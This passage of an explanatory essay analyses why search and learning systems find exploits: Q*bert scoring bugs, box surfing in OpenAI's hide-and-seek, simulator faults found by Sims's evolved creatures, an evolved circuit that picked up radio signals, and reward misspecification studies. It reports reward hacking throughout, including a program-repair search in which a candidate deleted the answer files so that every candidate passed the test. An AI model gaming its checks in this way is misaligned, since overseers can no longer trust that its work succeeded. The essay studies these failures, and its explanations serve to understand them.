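Their own experiment shows the exploration limit. They trained networks on short episodes first and lengthened them in stages, which lets the search test more copies in the same time. This helped in most games but hurt in Space Invaders. After two hours of training, the episodes still ended before the mother ship appeared, so no amount of noise in the weights could have led a network to the target that the Freiburg agents had learned to hit every time. Even after 10 hours, the two versions of the staged method averaged 1,448 and 1,611 points, against 2,031 for the plain strategy.

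### Other learners with very high scores

Four months before the Freiburg paper, a reinforcement-learning system that used no population had scored more than twice as much. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) introduced QR-DQN, an algorithm that learns to predict the whole range of future reward an action might bring, where earlier methods predicted only the average. It explores by taking some actions at random, and the share of random actions falls to 1% as training goes on. One variant averaged 572,510 points in Q*bert, while another that differed only in how it measured prediction errors averaged 26,646.

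A twentyfold gap between two nearly identical learners looks more like one of them finding something unusual than like a difference in skill. But the paper doesn't explain the score, and the blinking-platform bug is only one candidate, since the baiting loop can also go on indefinitely. The scoring method also favours lucky finds. The researchers froze and tested the network after every million frames and reported the best result from 200 million frames of training, so an exploit that the learner picked up and later lost would still count.

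Several later reinforcement-learning agents also scored in the hundreds of thousands. HyperAI's leaderboard, *Atari Games On Atari 2600 Qbert*, lists Agent57 at 580,328 points, R2D2 at 408,850, IMPALA at 351,200 and Ape-X at 302,391. MuZero, which plans ahead with a learned model of the game, scored 72,276, and DreamerV2, which also learns a model, scored 94,688. It would be a little surprising for those two to fall so far behind if ordinary good play led to several hundred thousand points, so the higher-scoring agents may have used the bug. This is weak evidence, because the systems differ in training time and much else, and the leaderboard doesn't show how any of them earned their points. Someone would have to watch the games to find out.

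### Luck, population size or training time?

Luck played a large part. One success in three runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%. The team had also done runs beyond the three in the table, comparing six values of $\mu$ from 10 to 400, with three runs at each, before choosing 50 for every game.

The scores in the table don't show whether the exploit appeared only at the longer training budget because the search had more chances to find it or because the search first had to become good at clearing the level. The second explanation seems likely given how the bug works, but chance alone could explain why no network had the exploit at the shorter budget. If a network's chance of finding it were the same in every hour and came to one in three over the whole run, it would be about 8% over the first fifth of the run, and all three networks would still be without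 the exploit 78% of the time.

A large population doesn't seem to have been enough by itself. OpenAI's strategy used equally large generations and ran for equally long, but none of its three runs ended with the exploit. That could easily be chance, since a strategy that succeeds one time in three will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. It could also be because OpenAI's version gives little weight to the best copy. The Freiburg team mentions preliminary experiments in which smaller populations still did well, but doesn't say whether any of them found the bug. If QR-DQN did use the same bug, a learner can find it without any population.

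The published scores also can't show whether a search found the bug and then lost it, because the team tested only the current network at each stage of training and never reports how the copies scored. With 798 copies in every generation, others may have triggered the blinking platforms in any of the six runs and contributed their 8% or quarter of 1% to the next update, without the updated network keeping the behavior.

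## Why did box surfing appear only after 380 million episodes of hide-and-seek?

Unlike in CoastRunners and Q*bert, each agent's problem in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment kept changing during training because its opponents were learning too. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) report in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* that box surfing, in which seekers ride around on top of a box, became established only after about 380 million episodes.

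Two teams of one to three agents play in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and movable ramps. Agents can walk, turn, grab an object and lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An episode lasts 240 steps. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, the seekers can't move for the first 96 steps, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena.

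After that, the hiders get 1 point for each step when all of them are out of sight and lose 1 point for each step when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Over the remaining 144 steps, a seeker can score from −144 to +144, and each extra step with a hider in view raises its total by 2. The only other part of the reward is a penalty for straying far outside the arena.

### How a seeker rides a box

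To surf, a seeker climbs a ramp, steps onto a box, grabs the box and then moves as usual. The box slides along with the seeker.

Nobody could do this in a real room. A person walks by pushing against the floor, and a person standing on a box can push only against the box, which pushes back equally hard. In the simulator, an agent moves by applying a force directly to its own body, and the force works whether or not the agent is touching the ground. If the agent is holding the box, the two accelerate together at

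$$a = \frac{F - f}{m_{\text{agent}} + m_{\text{box}}}$$

where $F$ is the agent's movement force, $f$ is the friction between box and floor, and the $m$ terms are the two masses. For a real person on a real box, nothing outside the pair would supply $F$.

Surfing lets a seeker look over walls as it moves. The boxes are too tall to climb without a ramp, as Quanta Magazine notes, so the seeker must start each ride at a ramp.

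### Exploit or fair play?

OpenAI wanted the seekers to find the hiders and rewarded them for doing so. A surfing seeker does find them, so surfing doesn't expose a gap between the reward and the goal. The team also had no particular strategy in mind when it built the game. It wanted to see what competition would produce, and OpenAI writes that it hadn't known the environment supported some of the results.

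Baker and colleagues list surfing among the ways agents exploited "small inaccuracies" in the design of the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, also puts hide-and-seek among the cases where agents exploited a weak environment rather than a badly chosen reward.

Surfing counts as specification gaming under the broad definition that Krakovna and colleagues use, which makes the designer responsible for the simulator as well as the reward. It is a mild case because the loose movement rule applied to every agent and the hiders could learn to defend against surfing. The loose rule would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to use the learned behaviour outside the simulator, since a robot that climbed onto a box to surf would not move.

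### Six stages

The main experiment went through six stages. The table converts episodes to steps at 240 steps per episode. The time for the last stage comes from Quanta Magazine, which puts surfing at almost 390 million episodes, slightly later than the paper does.

| Stage | Episodes so far | Steps so far | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | from the start | | Hiders run away and seekers follow |
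| Fort building | 25 million | 6 billion | Hiders lock boxes together, or against walls, as a shelter |
| Ramp use | 100 million | 24 billion | Seekers push a ramp to the shelter and climb in |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | 26 billion | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| Box surfing | 380 million | 91 billion | Seekers take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and ride to the shelter |
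| Surf defence | 458 million | 110 billion | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Bowen Baker told the online magazine Inverse that the agents played nearly 500 million games in five days, with about 4,000 running at a time. At that rate, box surfing took just under four days to appear.

Each defence removed the seekers' easiest way to score. Seekers can score by chasing hiders in the open, but once the hiders close themselves in a fort, seekers on the ground lose a point at every step unless they use a ramp to get over the wall. When the hiders lock the ramps far away, the seekers can no longer bring one to the fort, and the researchers expected the contest to end there.

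Seekers could still climb a ramp after the hiders had locked it. The hiders had also left their spare boxes unlocked, so a seeker could move a box to the ramp, climb onto it and ride it across the arena.

Box surfing would have been of little use before the hiders began locking the ramps, at about 110 million episodes. When the hiders are in the open, the seekers can reach them faster by walking, and while the ramps are loose, pushing one to the fort takes fewer steps than carrying a box to the ramp and riding back. Once the ramps were locked, the seekers took another 270 million episodes, or 65 billion steps, to make surfing a regular strategy, so the 380 million figure overstates how long they took to find it.

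A seeker may well have ridden a box by accident much earlier. The stage times presumably mark when a behaviour became common, and with thousands of games running at once, nobody would have noticed a single ride.

### Old skills in a new order

Surfing requires a seeker to carry a box to the edge of the arena, climb the locked ramp, step onto the box, grab it from above and steer towards the hiders. Seekers could already do most of this, as they had been steering towards hiders from the beginning and climbing ramps since about episode 100 million.

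The hiders learned to move boxes first, but the seekers could use that skill too. In the main experiment, all the agents used copies of one network, so what the hiders learned about handling boxes also changed the weights that controlled the seekers. Baker and colleagues report that agents with separate networks also reached all six stages, but needed more experience.

That left two new pieces: taking a box to a ramp, and holding onto a box while standing on it.

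The reward may have encouraged partial progress toward box surfing. A seeker standing on a box beside the locked ramp might see over the wall of a distant fort. Each step with a hider in view would be worth 2 points, and moving the box a little closer would improve the view. If so, training could have strengthened surfing gradually, much as it could have improved the boat's circle in CoastRunners. This is an inference from the rules, and it covers only the end of the sequence, because dragging a box to the edge of the arena earns nothing until the seeker has climbed onto it.

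Two other things probably delayed box surfing. Once the hiders were locking the ramps away, seekers had less reason to go near them, so they got less practice at climbing. The agents were also poor at using old skills in new settings. OpenAI gave trained agents separate test tasks and found that they could place objects precisely when building a shelter, but couldn't use that ability elsewhere without a lot more training. OpenAI's explanation is that the network had learned its skills in an entangled form that was hard to adjust. If the seekers' ramp climbing was similarly tied to pushing a ramp up to a fort, they may have had to relearn part of it for surfing.

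The hiders adapted to ramps much faster, in about 10 million episodes. They already moved and locked boxes during the preparation time, and defending against ramps meant doing the same with the ramps.

### No reward for exploring

The agents learned by PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can change the probability of an action. They explored through ordinary action noise, and the training objective included a small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out. The measure of spread is the *entropy* of the policy,

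$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln \pi(a\mid s)$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Baker and colleagues set the bonus at 0.01 times the entropy. In a choice between two actions, the entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.056 if one of them has a probability of 99%. An agent that gives up almost all its randomness in that choice therefore loses a bonus of only about 0.006, while its reward at each step is 1 or −1.

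The bonus keeps the network from becoming certain too quickly. It doesn't favor any particular behavior, because an agent spinning in an empty corner can collect as much of it as one experimenting with a box. No other part of the reward encouraged the agents to explore or touch objects.

OpenAI also trained agents that didn't play hide-and-seek and were instead rewarded for exploring. The program counted how often the agents had been in each state and rewarded them for reaching states they had rarely visited. In the simplest version, the state consisted only of the boxes' positions on the floor, so the agents could reach new states only by pushing boxes around. In the fullest version, the state included everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe.

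The agents moved boxes less as the state description grew, perhaps because they could reach new states without touching the boxes. As an illustration, suppose the program divides each measurement into ten intervals. Two coordinates for one box give 100 possible states, and an agent that leaves the box alone soon runs out of new ones. Ten measurements give ten billion possible states, and if some of the measurements describe the agent's own position and speed, it can find new states just by running about.

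Agents trained with a count-based novelty reward sometimes moved boxes, but without any apparent direction, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. Competition gave the boxes a use that the count-based reward did not. However, the comparison replaced competition with the novelty reward instead of combining them, so it doesn't show whether seekers with both rewards would have started surfing sooner.

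### What it took to reach ramp defence

Most published tests of the training set-up stop at the fourth stage, ramp defence. They show what the agents needed to get through about the first 100 million episodes, and are relevant to surfing only because it comes after that stage.

The clearest result concerns batch size, the amount of experience used in each update. OpenAI found that agents trained with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 did not reach ramp defence within the episodes allowed. From 32,000 upwards, larger batches made training much faster in hours but made little difference to the number of episodes needed. With the default settings, the agents took 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion steps, to reach ramp defence, somewhat more than the 110 million episodes given in the account of the six stages.

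Small batches probably failed because useful moves were rare. A small batch contains few episodes in which a hider locks a ramp away, so the luck of the starting positions and the other agents' moves doesn't average out. Small batches might still have succeeded with more training.

The *value function*, a second network that supplies the baseline for judging actions, also mattered. In the main experiment, it received information about the whole arena during training, including objects and opponents hidden from the agent. When Baker and colleagues limited it to what the agent could see, the agents didn't progress beyond using ramps, probably because a baseline computed from partial information doesn't separate the effect of a good move from that of a lucky situation behind a wall. The agents explored in the same way in both cases, so they seem to have failed because they learned less from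 their experience, not because they tried fewer things.

Later work reached ramp defence with less experience by changing where episodes began. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, used a simpler arena with one room, two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Their program saved situations from earlier play and started about 70% of new episodes from them. It more often chose situations where its estimates of future reward were uncertain or changing quickly. It often started the hiders inside the room while they were learning to build forts, and the seeker near the walls while the seeker was learning to use the ramp. The agents went through four stages with half the experience ordinary self-play needed.

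Chen and colleagues explain the reduction in experience with a repeated game of rock-paper-scissors, in which player 1 gets a reward only by winning $n$ rounds in a row. Random play takes about $3^n$ games to earn a reward, so the wait grows exponentially, as in the grid with the chest. If the learner can start at the last round, master it, and then work backwards, the experience needed grows only in proportion to $n$.

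Their arena has a single box, which the hiders use to block the door. The seeker then has no box to ride, so we can't learn anything about surfing from it.

Prior knowledge can shorten the early stages far more. In *AgentGarten* (2026), a pretrained AI model played one-against-one hide-and-seek, in which the hider prepared the scene before the seeker's turn. The model controlled its character by writing short programs, and after each round of five games it wrote down lessons for the next. In the recorded run, hiders built a shelter by round 4 (within 20 games), and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10 (within 50 games).

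The paper warns against reading this as a direct efficiency ratio, because the model had already learned about objects and tools, while the 2019 agents started from random weights. It reports no box surfing. General knowledge might not help much in discovering that exploit, since everyday experience suggests that a person can't drag the box they are standing on.

### What bears on surfing itself

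The most direct evidence comes from runs with less varied arenas. In the main experiment, the program generated new rooms and starting positions for each episode and varied the number of agents. When Baker and colleagues reduced this variety, some versions of the game produced only four stages and others only two. Agents that stopped at the fourth stage had learned to attack with ramps and to lock them away, but not to surf.

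Varied starting positions could help in the same way as Chen and colleagues' saved situations. In most random arenas, a seeker would have to carry a box a long way to reach a locked ramp. In a few, a box starts near where the hiders leave the ramp, and a seeker that climbs the ramp can step onto the box almost by accident. Those episodes let the seeker practice the last part of the sequence before it can manage the first. It would never get that practice if every episode started with the same layout and the box far from the ramp.

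Another possible explanation is that a less varied world may also be simpler, with fewer ways to break into a fort, and some versions may have offered little opportunity to surf. The result shows that the richer version of the game mattered, but not how much of the effect came from exploration.

The sample is also small, since the paper plots only three training runs. Even if all three produced surfing at around the same time, the true success rate could be as low as 37%, because three runs in a row would still succeed 5% of the time at that rate. The agents with separate networks also went through all six stages, which adds some support.

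In a variant where the hiders had to protect food, they learned to trap the seekers during the preparation time, while the seekers still couldn't move. This took about 70 billion samples, or roughly 290 million episodes if each sample was one step and episodes were as long as in the main game. The trick uses a rule that had applied since the first episode, and a human player would probably think of it quickly. So a strategy can take tens of billions of steps to emerge without depending on an obscure bug.

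### Other holes in the simulator

Packt Hub, a technology news site, repeats OpenAI's list of several other unintended strategies the agents found. Without a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders would in rare cases pick up a box and run away with it forever. Hiders also learned to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle could launch them into the air.

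Dharna and colleagues describe the running strategy in more detail. Early versions of the arena had no outer boundary. The hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall and ran backwards, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. The team added boundary walls and a penalty for going too far outside them. "Always" and "in rare cases" don't quite agree, but they could both be true if the strategy appeared in few training runs and never failed in those.

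This exploit is much closer to ordinary play than box surfing is. From the start of training, hiders run away, and one that happens to be carrying something large is harder to see. A hider earns a point for each additional step out of sight, so training can improve the escape gradually.

Hiders removed a ramp by pushing it into a corner at the right angle until it went through the wall. Unlike surfing, this depends on an error in how the simulator handles contact between objects, similar to faults found through artificial evolution in other simulators. It is also a better defence than locking, because seekers can still climb a locked ramp, and they need a ramp to get onto a box. If hiders had regularly removed every ramp, seekers could not have started surfing. Since surfing did emerge, either hiders seldom managed this or the team had fixed the wall by then.

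### Training time, opponents and starting positions

The researchers could easily have missed surfing. They thought the agents had finished learning after ramp defence, and they would have seen no new stage for most of the next 270 million episodes. Suppose surfing had been equally likely to take hold in every episode, with an average wait of 270 million episodes. If the researchers had stopped training 100 million episodes after ramp defence, they would have missed it about 69% of the time. A long stretch without new behaviour is therefore poor evidence that no new strategies are left to find.

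Stopping training late can also hide an exploit. After 458 million episodes the hiders were locking all the boxes, so someone who watched only the final agents might have seen no surfing. Nothing in CoastRunners countered the boat's loop in this way.

More training alone wouldn't have been enough. New seekers with random weights, facing hiders that already build closed forts and lock the ramps, would lose a point at nearly every step whatever they did, so they would get little reward signal for learning to climb. The seekers in the experiment learned to climb when a loose ramp still led straight to the hiders, and they kept enough of that skill to use it later for box surfing. Self-play produced this sequence because the hiders started out as incompetent as the seekers. A sequence of problems that arises from two sides adapting to each other is called a *self-play curriculum*.

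Self-play doesn't guarantee surfing either. Agents in the less varied arenas also had opponents that improved along with them, and some of those contests ended at ramp defence. Of the three conditions for surfing, varied starting positions have the most direct experimental support, although the experiment also changed the richness of the game. The need for long training is clear from the timing. The evidence for self-play is mainly the order in which the skills appeared, because no reported test set new seekers against fully trained hiders.

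## How did artificial evolution find faults in physics simulators?

Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, used artificial evolution to design both the bodies and the behaviour of simulated creatures, whereas the hide-and-seek agents' bodies were fixed. His four-minute film *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994) shows animals made of blocks that swim, jump and compete with one another. In his earlier attempts, creatures that should have walked fell over instead, and some swimmers propelled themselves by exploiting errors in the simulator's arithmetic.

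These stories come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts by researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated bodies. Several include enough detail to work out why the search found the fault and whether a small version of the exploit already raised fitness.

### Breeding a body and its controller together

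A creature's genes describe a set of blocks. They specify each block's size, the joint that connects it to its parent block, where it attaches, and a piece of control circuitry. The circuitry reads sensors for joint angle, touch and light, and its outputs act as muscle forces at the joints. As Sims explains in *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (1994), the genes can define a component and its circuitry once and then replicate it, so a single mutation can change four flippers together.

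In each generation the program does the following:

1. It grows every new creature from its genes and simulates it for about ten seconds.
2. It scores the creature on the task, for instance by how fast its centre of mass moves through the water.
3. It keeps the best fifth of the population and discards the rest.
4. It fills the empty places with offspring of the survivors. About 40% of these have one parent, and the others combine the genes of two. Random mutations alter sizes, joints and circuitry, mostly by small amounts, and now and then add a part.

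Sims usually used a population of 300 creatures, of which 60 survived each generation and 240 were replaced with new ones. He ran each evolution for 50 to 100 generations. A run of 100 generations tested about 24,000 different creatures and took around three hours on 32 processors of a Connection Machine CM-5, a parallel supercomputer of the time.

This search was far smaller than the earlier ones. The Q\*bert runs probably had at least a million episodes each, and box surfing took 380 million. By the $3/p$ rule, 24,000 trials give a 95% chance of finding a strategy only if it occurs on average at least once every 8,000 trials or so, unless selection can build it up from something easier. Sims's figures describe his finished system, and he may have used other settings when the exploits appeared, but he is unlikely to have been able to run millions of trials.

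Sims's selection rule was good at keeping a rare find. Survivors stay in the population unchanged, and each has offspring in proportion to its score. If 59 survivors score 1 and the sixtieth scores 10, the sixtieth produces about 35 of the 240 offspring. If it scores 100, it produces about 151. The descendants of a creature that got a large burst of speed from a simulator fault could therefore take over the population within a few generations. In the Q\*bert search, the size of a winner's lead made no difference, and the program discarded the winning copy after every update.

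### Falling instead of walking

Sims scored his creatures on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like movements. Instead, they became tall and rigid and toppled over, and some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further.

The simulator's physics was correct here, because a tall body does hold energy that it releases when it falls. The fault was in the score, which counted speed from any source.

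Evolution could improve tall, falling bodies gradually because each small increase in height raised the score. Suppose a uniform pole $H$ metres tall tips over while its foot stays put. Its centre starts $H/2$ metres above the foot and ends $H/2$ metres to one side, so its average horizontal speed over ten seconds is $H/20$ metres per second. A pole that is 10% taller therefore scores 10% more. Mutations to block size usually make small changes like this, and falling needs no muscles or timing. Walking is harder to start evolving, since a limb may not move the body anywhere until its joint, angle and rhythm fit together.

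In another such case from the collection, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook solution is to steer by small corrections, which requires a delicate balance between the wheels. Some of the robots spun their way to the light instead. The researchers worked out that an extremely large part of the genetic search space produces spinning, which made it easier to find. Spinning was also more robust than the textbook solution.

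To keep creatures from scoring by falling over, Sims ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until each creature's centre of mass had stopped sinking, and then began to score.

Peter Krcah, who bred jumping creatures in a different simulator, met the same problem twice. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a tower that didn't move. A uniform 15 cm body has its centre of gravity 7.5 cm up, and a 7 cm jump raises it to 14.5 cm. A uniform 29 cm tower has its centre of gravity at that height while standing still.

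Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so a creature gained nothing by standing still. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and appeared to jump almost ten times as well as before. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and somersaulted, which swung the foot high into the air. A longer pole swings its foot higher, so the new score still favoured each small increase in height.

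### Energy from arithmetic errors

A simulator advances in short time steps, calculating each new position and speed from the last. Sims's first simulator used the *Euler method*, the simplest way to do this, which assumes that speed and acceleration stay constant during each step. According to Lehman and colleagues, this worked well for typical motion, but errors could build up when something moved fast. Some swimmers twitched small body parts quickly, gained energy from the errors and reached unrealistic speeds.

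They name the Euler method as the cause without working through the error, but a weight on a spring is enough to show it. Let the weight have mass $m$, position $x$ and speed $v$, let the spring have stiffness $k$, and write $\omega^2 = k/m$. The weight then makes $\omega/2\pi$ swings per second. With a time step of $h$ seconds, the Euler method gives

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_n \qquad\qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\,\omega^2 x_n$$

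The energy of the weight and spring is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}m\,(v^2 + \omega^2x^2)$. When the new values go into this formula, the two terms containing $xv$ cancel, which leaves

$$E_{n+1} = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_n$$

A real spring without friction would keep the same energy forever. The simulated one gains energy at every step, wherever it is in its swing, because the method follows a straight line during each step, while the true motion curves.

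The gain depends heavily on how fast the weight swings. The table uses a thousand time steps per second and a starting energy of 1.

| Swings per second | Energy after one second |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 51 |
| 20 | 6.4 million |

Someone who watched a creature paddle once a second would probably notice nothing wrong.

The same formula may explain why the twitching parts were small. Since $\omega^2$ equals $k/m$, halving a part's mass doubles the rate at which it gains energy. In Sims's published system, a spring force pushes a joint back whenever it bends past its limit, so a small block beating against that limit behaves much like the weight in the example. Sims also based a muscle's strength on the largest cross-section of the two blocks it joined, so a tiny block on a big body may have had a muscle strong enough to jerk it very fast. The faulty early version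 may have differed in these details.

A small version of the exploit probably did help, so evolution could have reached the full version gradually, without a lucky accident. Water takes energy out of a moving part. If it removed half of the energy each second, the error in the example would add energy faster than the water removed it only above about four swings per second. Below that rate, a flipper would still lose slightly less energy than it should, so the same muscles would make it beat a little harder. Each mutation that shrank the part or quickened its beat would then add some speed, until the part passed the threshold and its energy began to grow without help from the muscles.

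Sims's published system uses the Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which samples the acceleration several times within each step, estimates its own error and shortens the step if the error is too large. He warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug that leaked energy, and even rounding errors, but he did not say how often this had happened. Researchers who later repeated his work on ordinary PCs used ready-made physics engines, and *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* describes deficiencies in those too.

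### A body that changed the time step

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of cells. To save computing time, their simulator set the length of its time step by the number of cells, using shorter steps for robots with many cells on the assumption that they were less stable. The search produced robots with only a few cells, which the simulator ran in long steps.

With time steps that long, a robot's lowest cells could be above the ground at one step and beneath it at the next, with no check in between. The simulator then pushed the cells back up. The robot had done no work to get below the ground, so the push gave it free energy. Repeated pushes made the robot vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

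The time step has a large effect on the size of the push. Suppose the upward force grows with depth, like a spring of stiffness $k$. A robot of mass $m$ that lands at speed $v$ can sink by up to $vh$ before the simulator reacts, and the spring then adds up to $\tfrac{1}{2}k(vh)^2$ of energy. As a share of the robot's own energy of motion, that is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}k\,(vh)^2}{\tfrac{1}{2}m\,v^2} = \frac{k\,h^2}{m} = h^2\omega^2$$

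which is the same quantity as in the Euler error. Doubling the time step quadruples it.

The time step depended only on the number of cells, so no movement could have lengthened it. If Cheney's team had fixed a large body in advance and evolved only the controller, the search would not have found this exploit, however many generations it ran. The towers also required a search that could change the body.

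It is harder to tell whether shrinking slightly helped the robots. Losing one cell would lengthen the simulator's time step slightly and strengthen the push, but damping absorbs weak pushes, and the robot would also lose muscle. Robots of intermediate size may have walked worse than larger ones without yet being able to vibrate usefully. Lehman and colleagues don't report whether the robots shrank cell by cell. A mutation that removed most of a body at once would have skipped the intermediate sizes.

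Cheney's team increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum size and adjusted the rule for the time step.

### Exploits that pay only in full

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a fault in the collision code. When the corners of two body parts touched in a certain way, an error threw the creature into the air. A creature probably earned nothing if the corners only nearly touched. But jointed blocks that flail about for ten seconds will often hit each other, and a single lucky contact is enough for a high score if the score is the greatest height reached, as it was in one of Sims's published versions.

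In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's AI class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament between programs they had written to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored copies of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited the match.

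A moderately distant move only wastes a turn, so there was no reward for going further out until an opponent crashed. But the network's output units were exponential, which made very distant moves easier to reach than they seem. A signal of $u$ would stand for a coordinate of roughly $e^u$, so a signal of 2.3 gives a square about 10 places away, while 9.2 gives one about 10,000 away. A few mutations could plausibly make the signal four times stronger, enough to move a thousand times further. An opponent that stored every square in a 10,000 by 10,000 block, at one byte each, would need 100 megabytes, more than an ordinary desktop computer had in 1997.

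In a 1997 experiment, Robert Feldt evolved programs to brake aircraft landing on a carrier by putting pressure on two drums attached to a cable. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. The programs braked so violently that the number for the force became too large to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator treated as a perfectly gentle landing. Until the force was large enough to roll over, braking harder should have lowered the score.

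Braking slightly too hard puts more stress on the aircraft and pilot, so selection would not lead from gentle braking to the overflow. But the search probably never started from gentle braking. Randomly generated programs can easily set enormous brake pressures, and if one in a few hundred did, the exploit could have been present in the first generation or soon after.

Another search tried to repair faulty software by mutating its code, and scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs that were still broken suddenly had perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and without them the test gave every candidate a perfect score. Because the deletion helped every candidate equally, selection could not favour the one responsible.

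A population is less likely to reach a strategy when the intermediate steps aren't rewarded, but it can still get there, even through steps that lower its score. Richard Lenski and colleagues bred self-copying programs in a system called Avida to see whether they would evolve its most complex rewarded function, which tests whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. About half of the populations did. In several of these, the line of descent included harmful mutations, two of which cut fitness by half, but the damaged programs lasted long enough for a later mutation to complete the function. The researchers wanted this function, so it wasn't an exploit, but selection would work the same way on an unintended one.

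### A circuit that picked up radio signals

These searches all ran in software, where someone could in principle have fixed the fault. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment on real transistors. Layzell wanted a circuit that would oscillate at 25 kHz without capacitors, which normally help set the timing. A computer used programmable switches to wire ten transistors together in different patterns, measured each circuit's actual output, and bred new patterns from the better ones.

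Transistors oscillate only under precise conditions, which random wiring is extremely unlikely to produce, as Layzell confirmed in preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation. He therefore gave credit for a strong output even if it was just noise, to get the search started. The score was

$$F = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr) & \text{if } f > 60\text{ Hz}\\[2ex] a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

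Here $a$ is the strength of the output and $f$ is its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples; $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest frequencies among those samples; and $k$ is a constant. A circuit first earns points for producing any output, and then for a steady frequency close to the target.

Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and kept changing frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the signals stayed steady enough during the two milliseconds of sampling to score well.

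The score rewarded each step towards a radio. An amplifier raises the first term whatever it amplifies, and a better aerial gives it more to amplify. If a signal in the room happens to be near 25 kHz, the second term rises too. Rewarding noise made both the oscillators and the radios possible, which is the risk Ecoffet and colleagues describe when designers add rewards to guide a search. Bird and Layzell don't report how many runs ended with a radio.

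Other circuits depended on the laboratory in stranger ways. Some used the oscilloscope measuring them as a connection to ground, and stopped working without it. Others oscillated until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Such a circuit worked again once the computer had reconfigured it, whether the iron was on or off, but failed if the computer set the switches in a different order. Layzell had scored the circuits on their output in that room, so the score did not favour circuits that would also work elsewhere.

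### How often does this happen?

The organisers of the collection sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. They received over 90 submissions (the journal version says 90). The first version presents 27 anecdotes and does not yet include the Q\*bert bugs. The journal version, which Lehman and colleagues published in 2020, has 32. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author, so the people who ran the experiments vouch for what happened. That is good evidence for the mechanisms, although some of the stories were more than 20 years old and had survived mainly by word of mouth.

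The collection is much weaker evidence of frequency. Researchers submitted stories they remembered as surprising, and the organisers chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection from them. Many of the stories describe valid solutions that exceeded expectations, or resemblances to living things, rather than exploits. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprises are common in digital evolution. The variety of the stories gives that some support, but nobody counted the searches that produced no surprises, so the 90 submissions could have come from a few hundred experiments or from tens of thousands.

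Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually report their final, successful experiments and leave out the earlier ones. For example, a researcher whose simulated creatures fall over instead of walking will change the scoring, run the search again and publish the creatures that walk. Published papers therefore omit many exploits, and collections of anecdotes omit the runs that found none, so neither shows how often exploits occur. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their systems surprise them. This would at least help estimate the rate, though it would still rely on memory.

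A few accounts roughly indicate how often repeated runs found an exploit, though they give no counts. Krcah's motionless towers appeared "occasionally". In *NERO*, a video game whose robot soldiers evolve during play, the robots "consistently" developed a wiggle that carried them straight up walls because of a bug in the game engine. Sims ran many separate evolutions for each task and found that they could produce completely different ways of moving, so a twitching swimmer in one run gives little indication of what the next would have produced.

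## Do stronger search and longer training find more exploits?

To answer this, researchers have to train many agents on the same flawed objective, change one thing about the search, and count how many agents end up with an exploit. A search can be stronger because the network is bigger and can carry out more complicated strategies, because training is longer and allows more time to refine them, or because exploration is wider and the agent tries more varied behaviour. Each of these can change without the others.

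### Larger networks and lower true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt mostly varied the size of the network. They used four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during a COVID epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards (proxies) for these tasks, trained agents on each proxy, and measured the agents on the true reward.

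The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many weights as the smallest, depending on the task.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
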